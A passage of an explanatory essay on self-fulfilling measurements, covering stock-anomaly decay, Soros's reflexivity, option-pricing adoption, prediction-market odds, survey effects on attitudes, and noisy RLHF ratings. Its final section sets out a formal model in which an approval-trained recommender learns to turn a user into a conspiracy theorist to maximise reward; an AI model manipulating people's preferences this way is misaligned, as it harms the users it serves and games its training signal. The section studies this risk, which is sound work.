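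*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, 2016) measures this decline for 97 published predictors. For each one, it calculates what an investor would have earned by buying the shares predicted to do well and betting against those predicted to do badly. Some published patterns are luck, because researchers search through a lot of data and publish what looks impressive, and lucky patterns fade whether or not anyone reads about them. To account for this, McLean and Pontiff looked separately at the years after the original data ended but before the study was published. Returns were 26 percent lower in those years than in the original data, and 58 percent lower after publication. A strategy that earned 10 percent a year in the original study would thus have earned 7.4 percent before publication and 4.2 percent afterwards. McLean and Pontiff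 attribute the difference, 32 percent of the original return, to investors who traded on the research.

Later studies disagree about how much of the decline publication caused. *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann, 2020) estimated that luck and selective publishing inflated the original returns by only about 12 percent, which would leave more of the decline to be explained by traders acting on the published research. But *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) found a similar decline in patterns that did not come from journals. A computer search of 29,000 accounting ratios picked out those that had predicted returns in past data, and these lost about half their predictive power in later years. Publication may therefore not be the cause. Traders could have found many of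 the same patterns on their own, or markets may have become harder to beat.

In *Anomalies Across the Globe* (2020), Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller studied 241 patterns in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. Investors everywhere could read the same journals, so publication alone does not seem to be enough to reduce returns. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading kept investors from exploiting the patterns in other countries. McLean and Pontiff similarly found that, within the United States, the strategies continued to earn more in shares that were risky or expensive to trade.

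## Case histories of Soros's booms, option pricing and prediction markets

George Soros, the hedge fund manager, built a theory around cases in which a mistaken share price changes the company's actual earnings, at least for a while. A trader who compares the price with the earnings may then see nothing wrong. Investors who bet against an overpriced share assume instead that the company's worth will stay the same while the price comes down.

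### Soros's theory of booms

In *The Soros Lectures* (2010), Soros starts from two propositions, fallibility and reflexivity. Fallibility means that people have a partial and distorted view of any situation they take part in. Reflexivity means that these views can influence the situation, because people act on them. Thinking therefore has two functions. In the cognitive function, people try to understand the world, and the facts should determine their views. In the manipulative function, they try to change the world, and their views influence the facts. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone thinks, but "This is a revolutionary moment" may become true if enough people believe it.

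Soros argues that when both functions operate at once, neither has an independent variable, a quantity set from outside that could determine the other variable. Investors base their view of a company on its earnings, but the earnings may depend partly on what investors think. Soros concludes that the outcome is uncertain in a way that nothing in physics is.

Soros doesn't claim that this uncertainty always matters. Negative feedback, which brings people's views and the facts closer together, is more common than positive feedback, which drives them apart. In *The Theory of Reflexivity*, a speech to economists, Soros (1994) said that reflexivity is significant because it occurs only intermittently. If it were always present, it would just be another way of describing ordinary events.

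In *Financial Markets*, Soros (2009) argues that a boom needs a real trend and a misconception about it, which strengthen each other. If the boom survives setbacks, investors become more confident. Eventually expectations are so far from reality that people begin to doubt them, but inertia keeps the boom going through a "twilight period". Then the trend reverses and reinforces itself in the other direction. The fall is usually faster than the rise, because investors who borrowed money have to sell.

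Soros's simplest example is property. Banks lend against the value of buildings and assume that their lending does not affect it. But easy credit raises property prices, which makes existing loans look safer, so banks relax their standards and lend more. Soros describes the same mistake in the lending boom of the 1970s, when banks judged countries such as Brazil by the ratio of debt to national income or exports. The banks' own loans improved these ratios, which encouraged further lending until the crisis of 1982.

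### How takeovers raised earnings per share

When Soros first published his theory in 1987, he illustrated it with the conglomerate boom of the late 1960s. Conglomerates bought businesses in many industries, often paying with their own shares. Investors valued them by their growth in earnings per share, which is a company's profit divided by its number of shares.

Suppose a conglomerate earns $10 million a year and has 10 million shares, so it earns $1 per share. Investors expect fast growth and pay $30 a share, or 30 times earnings. A duller company also earns $10 million, but investors value it at only 10 times earnings, or $100 million. The conglomerate buys it with 3.33 million new shares worth $30 each. The conglomerate now earns $20 million on 13.33 million shares, or $1.50 per share. Earnings per share have grown by 50 percent, although neither business has improved.

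If investors take this as the growth they expected, they will keep paying 30 times earnings, and the share price will rise to $45. The conglomerate can then use its more expensive shares to buy a larger company.

| | Annual earnings | Number of shares | Earnings per share | Price at 30 times earnings | Price at 10 times earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 million | 10.0 million | $1.00 | $30.00 | $10.00 |
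| After one takeover | $20 million | 13.3 million | $1.50 | $45.00 | $15.00 |
| After two | $40 million | 17.8 million | $2.25 | $67.50 | $22.50 |
| After three | $80 million | 23.7 million | $3.38 | $101.25 | $33.75 |

The misconception is that this growth is independent of the share price. But the growth is real in one sense. Suppose 10 times earnings was the right value for every company all along. Then a share in the conglomerate was worth only $10 at the start, but $33.75 after three takeovers. The mistaken price has more than tripled the shares' real value, at the expense of people who sold their companies for overvalued shares.

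To keep growing by 50 percent with each takeover, the conglomerate has to double the size of its purchases every time, so the tenth would have to be 512 times as large as the first. Eventually it runs out of companies to buy or meets one that can resist. Soros dates the turning point of the real boom to a conglomerate called Leasco's failed attempt to take over a large New York bank.

If investors then lower their valuation to 10 times earnings, the share price falls by two-thirds. The conglomerate also stops growing, because buying companies at 10 times earnings with shares valued at 10 times earnings leaves earnings per share unchanged. This seems to prove the doubters right. Soros recalls that problems the conglomerates had hidden came to light and earnings collapsed. The president of one of them, Ogden Corporation, told him, "I have no audience to play to."

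### Objections to the theory

The economist Robert Solow thought that Soros had misused one of the most basic terms in economics. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books compared this to accusing a carpenter of not knowing how to use a chisel. The reviewer agreed that Soros's presentation was garbled but suspected that his main offence was challenging economists on their own ground. Soros's argument does have a logical gap, because two quantities that depend on each other can still have a definite solution, as they do in Simon's election forecast. The conglomerate's growth is hard to predict because nobody knows how long investors will keep paying 30 times earnings, and the circularity alone does not make it so.

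Critics also say the theory offers little that is new. *Reflexivity unpacked* (2014) breaks it into parts, such as self-reinforcing feedback and uncertainty, that other researchers had already analysed well. In *Reflexivity in Social Systems*, Umpleby (2007) finds the theory quite compatible with second-order cybernetics, the study of systems that include their own observers. He still regards Soros's work as a useful application of those ideas to economics and politics. In an essay for the *Journal of Economic Methodology*, Soros himself names several forerunners, including the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies, and John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to guessing which face other people will pick in a beauty contest.

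Soros replies that the critics are right "only up to a point". He says the theory deserves attention because economists have so studiously ignored something so obvious. This is too harsh, since Grunberg and Modigliani published on the problem in 1954. Soros argues that a mistaken price can change a company's earnings or a country's ability to borrow, and he is more justified in complaining that people reduce his theory to the claim that psychology influences markets. He thinks behavioral economics covers only half of the loop, because it studies how people's errors affect prices but not how those prices affect earnings or borrowing.

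The theory's biggest weakness is that it's hard to prove wrong. Soros admits that his model cannot predict whether a boom will survive a setback. If the boom survives, he counts the setback as a successful test, and if it doesn't, as the turning point. He expected the emerging market crisis of 1997–98 to end what he calls a "super-bubble" of credit, but the bubble grew for another decade. In 2008 he got the general direction of markets right but still lost heavily on some positions because he underestimated how much prices would swing. His teacher, the philosopher Karl Popper, held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. Soros concedes that by this standard his theory is, strictly speaking, pseudo-scientific, and he says the same of the efficient market theory he opposes.

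Soros offers his investment record as evidence, but one investor's success can't show which of his ideas produced it. The conglomerate case isn't conclusive either, because he chose it knowing how it ended. Researchers could test the narrower claim that when a company's share price rises for a reason unrelated to its business, such as joining an index, the company issues more shares and makes more takeovers, and its earnings per share then rise. This would be a better test than matching the charts of past booms because it could show the claim to be false.

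*Reflexivity unpacked* also argues that Soros largely ignores the role of shared stories and assumptions. He does not explain why so many investors in the conglomerates accepted the same misleading measure of growth at the same time, when a few sceptics could have spotted the problem by checking how the growth came about. The paper concludes that markets become unstable when too few people think differently enough to notice such anomalies.

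### An option formula that traders adopted

A share option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price until a set date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, and Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, published a more rigorous derivation. The formula's history is better evidence about reflexivity than Soros's booms, because anyone can compare the formula's predictions with recorded prices.

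The reasoning works even in a very simple market. Suppose a share costs $100 and in a month will be worth either $120 or $90. An option to buy it for $100 will then be worth either $20 or nothing. A trader can get the same result without the option by borrowing $60, free of interest, and buying two-thirds of a share for $66.67. If the share rises, the holding is worth $80, which leaves $20 after repaying the loan. If the share falls, it is worth $60, which leaves nothing. The trader has put in the other $6.67, so the option should also cost $6.67, however likely the share is to rise. If someone will pay $8 for the option, the trader can sell it, take out the same loan, buy the same two-thirds of a share, and keep $1.33 whether the share rises or falls.

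This kind of trading, called arbitrage, pushes the option's price towards $6.67, but only if traders know that figure. Black, Scholes and Merton extended the reasoning to shares whose prices move continuously. Every input to their formula can be observed directly except the share's volatility, which is how much its price will fluctuate.

Black and Scholes checked their formula against a New York broker's diaries and found that it matched only approximately, with sellers generally getting higher prices than it implied. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) recounts that early prices on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973, were even further from the formula. By the late 1970s the differences between market prices and the formula's had become too small to matter economically.

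MacKenzie, a sociologist, attributes this partly to the formula itself. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, which they used to find options on the same share that were expensive or cheap relative to one another. They then sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones. Running the formula backwards gives the volatility that an option's price implies. The formula's most important test was whether all options on the same share with the same end date implied the same volatility, and these trades helped it pass by pushing prices towards that pattern.

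Traders and regulators also made the formula's assumptions more realistic. The formula assumes that trading costs nothing and that investors can borrow freely to buy shares, which was far from true in 1973. Regulators later let professional options traders borrow the full cost of the shares they held to offset their risks, provided the number of shares was close to what the theory prescribed. The exchange's lawyer told MacKenzie that the theory had also rid options of their association with gambling. MacKenzie and Millo conclude in *Constructing a market, performing theory* that the theory succeeded because markets changed and traders used it, not because it described a pattern that already existed.

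The close fit ended with the crash of 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about 20 percent in a day and futures contracts on it fell by 29 percent. Under the formula's assumptions about share prices, the probability of such a fall in the futures was about 1 in 10<sup>160</sup>. Since then, options on the same share or index have implied different volatilities depending on their set price.

The use of such formulas may have contributed to the 1987 crash. To reproduce an option, a trader has to sell shares as the price falls. If many traders do this at once, they can cause the kind of sudden drop that the formulas treat as almost impossible. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* gives the crash as its main example of a model whose use undermines its assumptions.

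### Did traders make the formula true?

Prices could also have moved towards the formula because it was correct and traders learned that it was. MacKenzie answers that the fit got worse again after 1987, which a permanently correct formula would not explain. But learning could explain both changes. The formula may have been approximately right for the calm markets of the 1970s, and traders may have learned in 1987 that crashes are more likely than it assumes. MacKenzie replies that the change in option prices is too large to be only an adjustment to the real risk of crashes, which suggests that something besides learning was involved.

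In his later book *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) accepts that a better fit between prices and a formula after the formula comes into use is consistent with self-confirmation but does not prove it. Even measuring the fit is difficult. The economist Mark Rubinstein found options on Polaroid shares selling for $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the shares stayed at $37.50. He had to average such prices, and he left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day.

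Black's price sheets allow a sharper test of whether the model moved the market. To calculate the prices, Black had to estimate each share's volatility, and some of his estimates must have been wrong. If option prices moved towards his figures even in those cases, the sheets were moving the market. If they moved towards the prices implied by the shares' later volatility, traders were learning from something else. Researchers could also compare options on the sheets with similar options that were left off, to help separate the sheets' effect from that of the general fall in trading costs.

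MacKenzie doesn't think traders could have made just any formula come true. If Black and Scholes had made an algebraic mistake that doubled their published prices, people who bought options at those prices would have kept losing money to the people who sold them. In the simple market above, an option priced at $13.33 gives its seller a riskless profit of $6.67. The cost of reproducing the option with shares and a loan limits how far its price can move, much as an independent estimate of a company's worth limits the index effect. A self-confirming formula can therefore move prices furthest where no such calculation is possible, or where the calculation depends on something as uncertain as future volatility.

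### Election odds as public signals

On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents is commonly read as a 60 percent chance. These markets became prominent in 2024 by signalling that Donald Trump would win the presidency when polls did not, according to KSL's *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets*. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that traders exchanged $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections and $2.7 billion on the 2026 elections.

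Odds can make a race look less close than a poll does. If a candidate's expected vote share is 52 percent and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the candidate has a 79 percent chance of winning. A voter who sees "79 percent" may think the race is over, but not one who sees "52 percent". Jared DeMarinis, who runs elections in Maryland, told AFP he worries that lopsided odds could lower turnout (*Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation*, The Straits Times, 2026). Evidence from the French overseas territories gives some support to this concern, but voters there knew the result almost for certain, and a 79 percent chance is much weaker information.

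The odds may have more influence on donors, journalists and party leaders. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that a public price lets them coordinate, because each can see what the others are likely to believe. The main example is Joe Biden's debate with Trump on 27 June 2024. Polymarket's odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19 percent before the debate to 33 percent during it and about 50 percent the next day. Donors and politicians were then reacting to both the debate and the widely quoted odds.

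But they had also watched the debate, and Nechepurenko does not claim that the market caused their panic. The paper proposes an index of how much influence a price change should have, based on whether the change lasts, whether traders agree and how many of them are behind it. Trump's price rose 11 cents after the debate, but only 2 cents of that rise remained four hours later. It rose about as much after the July attempt to assassinate him, and the whole rise lasted. The index therefore predicts that the July rise had more influence. The paper doesn't check this prediction against donations, endorsements or votes, and part of the index relies on an assumed value because the data on traders were missing.

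Nechepurenko also writes that research clearly shows that elites are much more sensitive to such signals than voters, citing Rothschild and Malhotra's survey and Farjam's voting experiment. Neither study tested donors or party leaders, so they do not establish the claim. It is plausible, though, and fits Mallory McMorrow's account of how her donors reacted to an invented poll.

### Large bets and distorted odds

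If odds influence people, someone might pay to change them. In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Trump through Polymarket, which temporarily raised Trump's odds. Earlier markets had prevented such large bets by limiting each person's stake, for example to $3,500 per market on PredictIt. Kalshi says that other traders limit manipulation because they can profit by betting against a false price.

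*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) tested this argument in a computer simulation. Simulated bettors receive noisy information about public opinion, update their estimates, and buy or sell when the price differs from those estimates. The researchers then add a "whale", a bettor with far more money and a mistaken view. The whale moves the price in proportion to its share of the money in the market and the size of its mistake. The price usually recovers quickly, but it takes longer if other bettors learn slowly or treat the price as evidence.

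The simulation makes distorted odds easier to correct in one respect, because every bettor keeps receiving information about true public opinion. Real bettors have to rely on polls, which may all be wrong in the same direction. Smart and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which small markets resisted manipulation, but also research showing that traders with enough money can keep prices distorted for some time. Researchers could run a field test by placing large bets at random times in real markets and recording how quickly the odds recovered. This would measure the effect of money on odds, but not whether voters responded while the odds were wrong. The simulation cannot show this either, since its public opinion changes at random and never reacts to the price. Smart and colleagues call the effect of prediction markets on democratic processes "empirically unresolved".

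### The 2026 midterms

By the 2026 campaign, both companies had partnerships with major news organisations, so many more people could see the odds. Before the vote, ABC News' *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026) reported that the markets had heavily favoured a losing candidate in a primary for governor of Wisconsin, where the polls were also far off. High odds were not enough to win that race, though they could still have added a point or two to the candidate's vote. The article also reported that Kalshi had suspended Laurie Buckhout, a congressional candidate in North Carolina, for three years for trading on her own race.

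Prediction-market odds affected how people interpreted the result of June's mayoral primary in Los Angeles. During the count, the odds favoured Spencer Pratt to finish second and reach the final round. When he didn't, online influencers cited the odds as evidence of fraud. Kalshi later told its paid promoters not to question official results.

Evidence since the election is mostly about accuracy. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that the markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the race but did better near election day, when the polls were out of date. *Prediction markets, polls took different paths to the right answers* (Petrila, 2026) reports that both were right in Ohio, though they got there differently. Neither finding shows whether the odds changed any votes. Kalshi's statement that events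 with 60 percent odds happen nearly 60 percent of the time doesn't either, because odds that influenced the outcome could be just as accurate.

So far, people have argued that odds affect votes more often than they have measured the effect. Large bets could help researchers measure it, because they can move the odds on a day when nothing has changed in the campaign. Researchers could compare donations, news coverage and early ballots just before and just after such a bet, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with postal ballots and polls in Geneva. The odds would have to stay distorted long enough for people to notice and react, and an effect of a few tenths of a point on votes would be hard to detect in a single election. Donations may be easier to study, since campaigns receive them every day and must report many of them.

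## Surveys and published norms that change attitudes

Polls and market odds influence people who see the published figure, but a survey can also influence the people who answer it, even before its results are published. In what psychologists call the question-behavior effect, asking people whether they intend to do something changes how likely they are to do it. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which researchers asked students whether they intended to exercise. Two months later, 26 percent of them reported exercising, compared with 14 percent of students who had not been asked.

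### The effect of being asked

Most of the evidence shows much smaller effects. Wood and colleagues combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.15 after adjusting for studies that probably went unpublished. If half of people would do something anyway, an effect of 0.24 raises that share by about 11 percentage points, and an effect of 0.15 raises it by about 7.

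A later review of health behavior, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020), found an even smaller effect. It combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.06, or less than 3 points on the same scale. It also found signs of publication bias, the selective publishing of striking results. The average was −0.02 in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, compared with 0.09 in the other 37.

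That comparison suggests that selective reporting could explain the whole effect, but the review also found a larger average effect in trials with a low risk of bias, judged by features such as proper random assignment, than in weaker trials (0.07 versus 0.03). Results also varied among the registered trials, and two-thirds of their participants came from one trial of bowel cancer screening. The effect may be real for some behaviors and absent for others. It averaged 0.50 in two small studies of flossing, but 0.04 in six studies of health screening with more than 56,000 people.

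In a 1987 study, undergraduates who were asked to predict whether they would vote were substantially more likely to vote. Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the experiment with a larger group that was more like the American electorate and found no evidence of an effect. The repeat experiment included 1,160 registered voters, according to J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*.

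Researchers have proposed several explanations for why asking people about a behavior changes what they do. The question may bring an existing attitude to mind, so that people act on it more often. It may remind them of an uncomfortable gap between what they do and what they think they should do. Or imagining the behavior may make it feel more likely. Only the first explanation implies that asking brings people's actions closer to their own views. It also predicts that a question will discourage people who dislike the behavior, which some studies have found. But Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations across the 116 tests.

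Hospitals increasingly ask patients to report on their own health. In *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes*, Long, Huberts and colleagues (2025) estimate that answering such questionnaires made patients 17 percent more likely to change in the measured way, mostly by doing things such as attending a check-up or getting vaccinated. The estimate comes from only seven articles, whose results varied widely. Only one of the nine articles in the full review measured a change in what patients thought rather than what they did.

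Researchers can't measure an attitude without asking about it, so it is hard to find out whether the question changes the attitude, but they can compare people they ask twice with people they ask once. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, did this with six classic political science experiments and 13,163 American adults. An influential 2021 study had found that asking about an attitude at the start of an experiment does not bias the estimated effect of whatever comes next, and Jordan and colleagues also favour asking twice in most cases. This is more reassuring about experiments than about surveys, because the comparison between groups would still be correct if the first question shifted everyone's attitude by the same amount.

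### Learning what the neighbours think

Publishing the answers can have a larger effect, especially if people are wrong about what others think. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott studied such a case in Saudi Arabia (*Misperceived Social Norms*, 2020), where few women worked outside the home and husbands commonly had the final say on whether their wives did. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. On average, each man knew about half his group.

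The men answered anonymously on their phones, and 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 percent, and 72 percent guessed too low.

Half of the men, chosen at random, then saw the true figures for their group. Afterward, all the men chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matched women with jobs. The researchers phoned the men three to five months later and reached about three-quarters of them.

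| Outcome | Men not shown the figures | Men shown the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife later applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife later interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% (not significant) |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |

Sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 percent among men who had not overestimated support and fell slightly, from 31 to 28 percent, among those who had, as expected if the men were reacting to the correction. But the second group was small, and the difference between the two reactions could be due to chance. Husbands also reported the later outcomes by phone, and those who had seen the figures may have felt freer to say that their wives were looking for work.

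Another experiment avoided that problem by using a company's records. A Saudi survey firm offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. It told a random group of the women that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share choosing the mall job from 18 to about 33 percent, and the share who turned up to do it from 15 to about 26 percent.

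To check whether the men claimed to support women's work only because they thought researchers wanted to hear it, the researchers gave some participants in the national survey a list of policy statements and asked only how many they agreed with. For a random part of this group, the list also included the statement about women's work. The difference in the average count between the two groups gives an estimate of the share who support that statement, without any individual having to reveal their view of it. This method gave 80 percent support, almost the same as the 82 percent who agreed when asked directly.

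### Changed values and changed willingness to voice them

The Saudi men may have acted differently without changing their minds. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask for their opinions again after showing them the figures, so they can't rule out persuasion. But the effect on sign-ups was just as large among men who had supported women working from the start and so needed no persuading. If nobody's opinion changed, a second anonymous survey would again have found 87 percent support. The published figure would then have been a fixed point, even though publishing it changed what people did.

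The economist Timur Kuran calls the underlying behavior preference falsification. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he defines a private preference as what a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference as what the person conveys to others. Falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the idea to explain why some revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a small increase in the opposition's apparent size can bring the government down. Suppose ten people all privately oppose a government. One says so publicly whatever the others do. The second and third will each speak up once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits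 for nine. Only the first person speaks. If the second becomes slightly bolder and needs only one other person to have spoken, the second speaks, then the third, and eventually all ten. Public opposition rises from 10 to 100 percent even though private opposition was 100 percent all along, so someone who knew only what people said in public would wrongly conclude that their values had changed.

*From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) reports an experiment that measured private and public behaviour separately. The researchers recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area in 2018. Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 presidential election, but Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city, so the researchers could truthfully tell a random half of participants that Trump had won locally and the other half that Clinton had. Participants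 could then earn an extra dollar by authorising a donation to an organisation strongly opposed to immigration. Half were promised anonymity. The others read that individual decisions would appear on a website for participants, in wording that suggested their names might appear too.

Among people who heard that Clinton had won, 30 percent authorised the donation in private but only 20 percent in public. Among those who heard that Trump had won, 31 percent did so in private and 33 percent in public. The news about Trump removed the reluctance to donate openly but had no detectable effect on private donations. It also raised participants' average estimate of the share of local voters with anti-immigration views from 43 to 50 percent.

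Judged by public donations alone, hostility to immigration would have seemed about two-thirds more common in the second group. Private donations hardly differed, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference of about six points in either direction. The experiment also cannot show whether the news about Trump removed a stigma or the news about Clinton created one. The researchers favour the first explanation because of an earlier online experiment in the weeks around the 2016 election. Before the vote, people who had no news of Trump's rising popularity were less willing to donate when a surveyor would know. This difference disappeared after Trump won.

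Other people's reactions changed too. The researchers asked about 1,800 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. The Democrats gave more to a person who had donated publicly in an area Trump had won than to one who had done so in an area Clinton had won. They probably did so because they thought the first donor might only have been going along with the neighbours.

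A change in what people say may eventually change their values too. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that when people voice a view more openly, others hear it more often and may come to share it. Neither experiment lasted long enough, or measured private opinion often enough, to test this.

### Polls designed to change opinion

Deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is designed to change the opinions it measures. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then invite them to discuss the issues for a few days with the help of briefing materials, moderators and experts. Afterwards, they ask the same questions again in a confidential questionnaire.

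One of the largest American examples, America in One Room, brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the country for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn, 2021) reported that Democrats and Republicans moved much closer together on many proposals, compared with a group that answered the same questions without attending. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79 to 40 percent. A follow-up, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found that a year later participants still differed from the comparison group in how they intended to vote and how they voted.

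These changes are far larger than any published poll has produced, but they came from days of reading and discussion rather than from seeing a single number. Fishkin argues that the later opinions deserve more weight. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study policy, and an ordinary poll records their reactions to questions they have barely considered. A deliberative poll shows what the public would think if it had the time and information.

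This argument depends on the organisers, who choose the briefing materials, the experts and the proposals for discussion. Different choices might have led participants to different conclusions. Participants may also soften their views because they have come to like the people they disagree with, which is a real change of opinion but not necessarily a better-informed one. The 500 people who attended are also no longer typical of the public, so a government that followed their conclusions could be acting against the wishes of nearly everyone else.

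Organisers could partly test this by running the same event several times with different materials and moderators. If the groups reached similar conclusions, the change in opinion would probably reflect the issues themselves. If each group moved towards its own organisers' emphasis, the later opinion would deserve no more weight than the first. Even a consistent result would describe what people would want after reflection, whereas an ordinary poll describes what they want now.

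### Whether there was a value to measure

Some people may have no settled opinion for a survey to record or for discussion to improve. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how stable people's moral choices are when nobody tries to influence them. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as the years of life a transplant would add, their number of dependent children, and past violent crimes. Every session had 60 choices, including the same six cases shown twice each.

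The 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks changed their answers to the same case 6 to 20 percent of the time on average. They were least consistent on cases with many considerations on each side. Answers in the original pool were probably less stable than this, because about a thousand other people dropped out or failed attention checks.

Some participants came to rely more heavily on whichever feature they cared about most. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or tired and looking for a shortcut. Others kept considering many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but they conclude that a system cannot distinguish the two using choices alone, so people would also have to explain their reasons.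 Researchers have also begun to model formally which of a person's changing values a system should serve.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the more radical argument that many of the ratings developers use for RLHF may not record preferences at all. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases, people have relevant concerns but construct a preference on the spot, so their answer depends on which concern comes to mind.

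Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in existing rating data. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The researchers class this as a non-attitude. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. That looks like a constructed preference, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

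In one dataset, when the same person rated two near-identical exchanges, the ratings differed by at least 15 points about 20 percent of the time. The researchers examined 44 of these inconsistent pairs in which the exchanges were exactly the same, and classed 57 percent as non-attitudes and 32 percent as constructed preferences. These percentages cover only inconsistent pairs, so they do not mean that most ratings are meaningless. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, 17 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

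Random errors only partly average out over many raters. If 70 percent of people would choose answer A but each makes a mistake one time in ten, 66 percent will appear to choose it, which is still a majority but a smaller one. Errors that lean in one direction are more damaging. Ghafouri and colleagues report that less consistent raters rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing these raters reversed the majority's judgment on 18.6 percent of requests. However, someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of this pattern.

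The reward models described earlier can also accommodate some inconsistency. If a person prefers A three times out of four, a model that predicts A with 75 percent probability has correctly captured a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, and they agree that raters probably have stable views when one answer is clearly better. They object that the same model would treat a random choice in the "Hello" example as information about values. They have not shown that removing such ratings produces a better reward model, which they call an open question.

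They suggest checking whether an answer stays the same over time and when the wording changes. Saudi opinions on women working do well on both checks, at least in aggregate. In a 2010–11 survey, 79 percent of men aged 18 to 35 were in favour, close to the 82 percent that Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2018 and the 80 percent they found with an indirect method. Some men may have changed their minds in opposite directions, so these figures do not prove that each man had a settled view. But they are strong evidence that majority support existed long before the researchers told anyone about it.

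## Models of AI systems that learn from people they influence

A poll measures what people think, and an honest polling company has no reason to prefer one answer to another. Training a chatbot on approval, by contrast, strengthens any behavior that raises its ratings. Better answers raise ratings, but so does influencing people until they approve of the answers they already get. An induced preference shift is a change in what a person wants that is caused by the system serving that person. If such a shift raises ratings, trial-and-error training can teach the system to cause it, even if no developer intended it.

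### How influence can pay

Engineers often use a Markov decision process to describe a system that makes a series of choices. At each step the system observes the state of the world, picks an action and receives a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. Engineers train the system to get the highest total reward over a number of steps called the horizon.

The standard version has one reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues replaced it with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which the system's actions can change the person's state of mind, written $\theta$. Each state of mind has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so one version of a person may like an action that another version hates. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, the total reward is

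$$R_\theta(\text{step } 1) + R_\theta(\text{step } 2) + \dots + R_\theta(\text{step } H).$$

The formula leaves open which $\theta$ should do the judging.

Their main example is Bob, who initially dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step a recommender can show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views. Original Bob scores conspiracy theories at −100 and doing nothing at 10. Conspiracy-theorist Bob scores conspiracy theories at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Suppose Bob judges each step by the views he holds at that moment.

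| Number of steps | Total if the system always does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The system loses 100 points the first time it influences Bob and gains 100 each time after that. Over any horizon longer than two steps, its best strategy is therefore to make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Recommenders trained on long-run clicks add up rewards in the same way.

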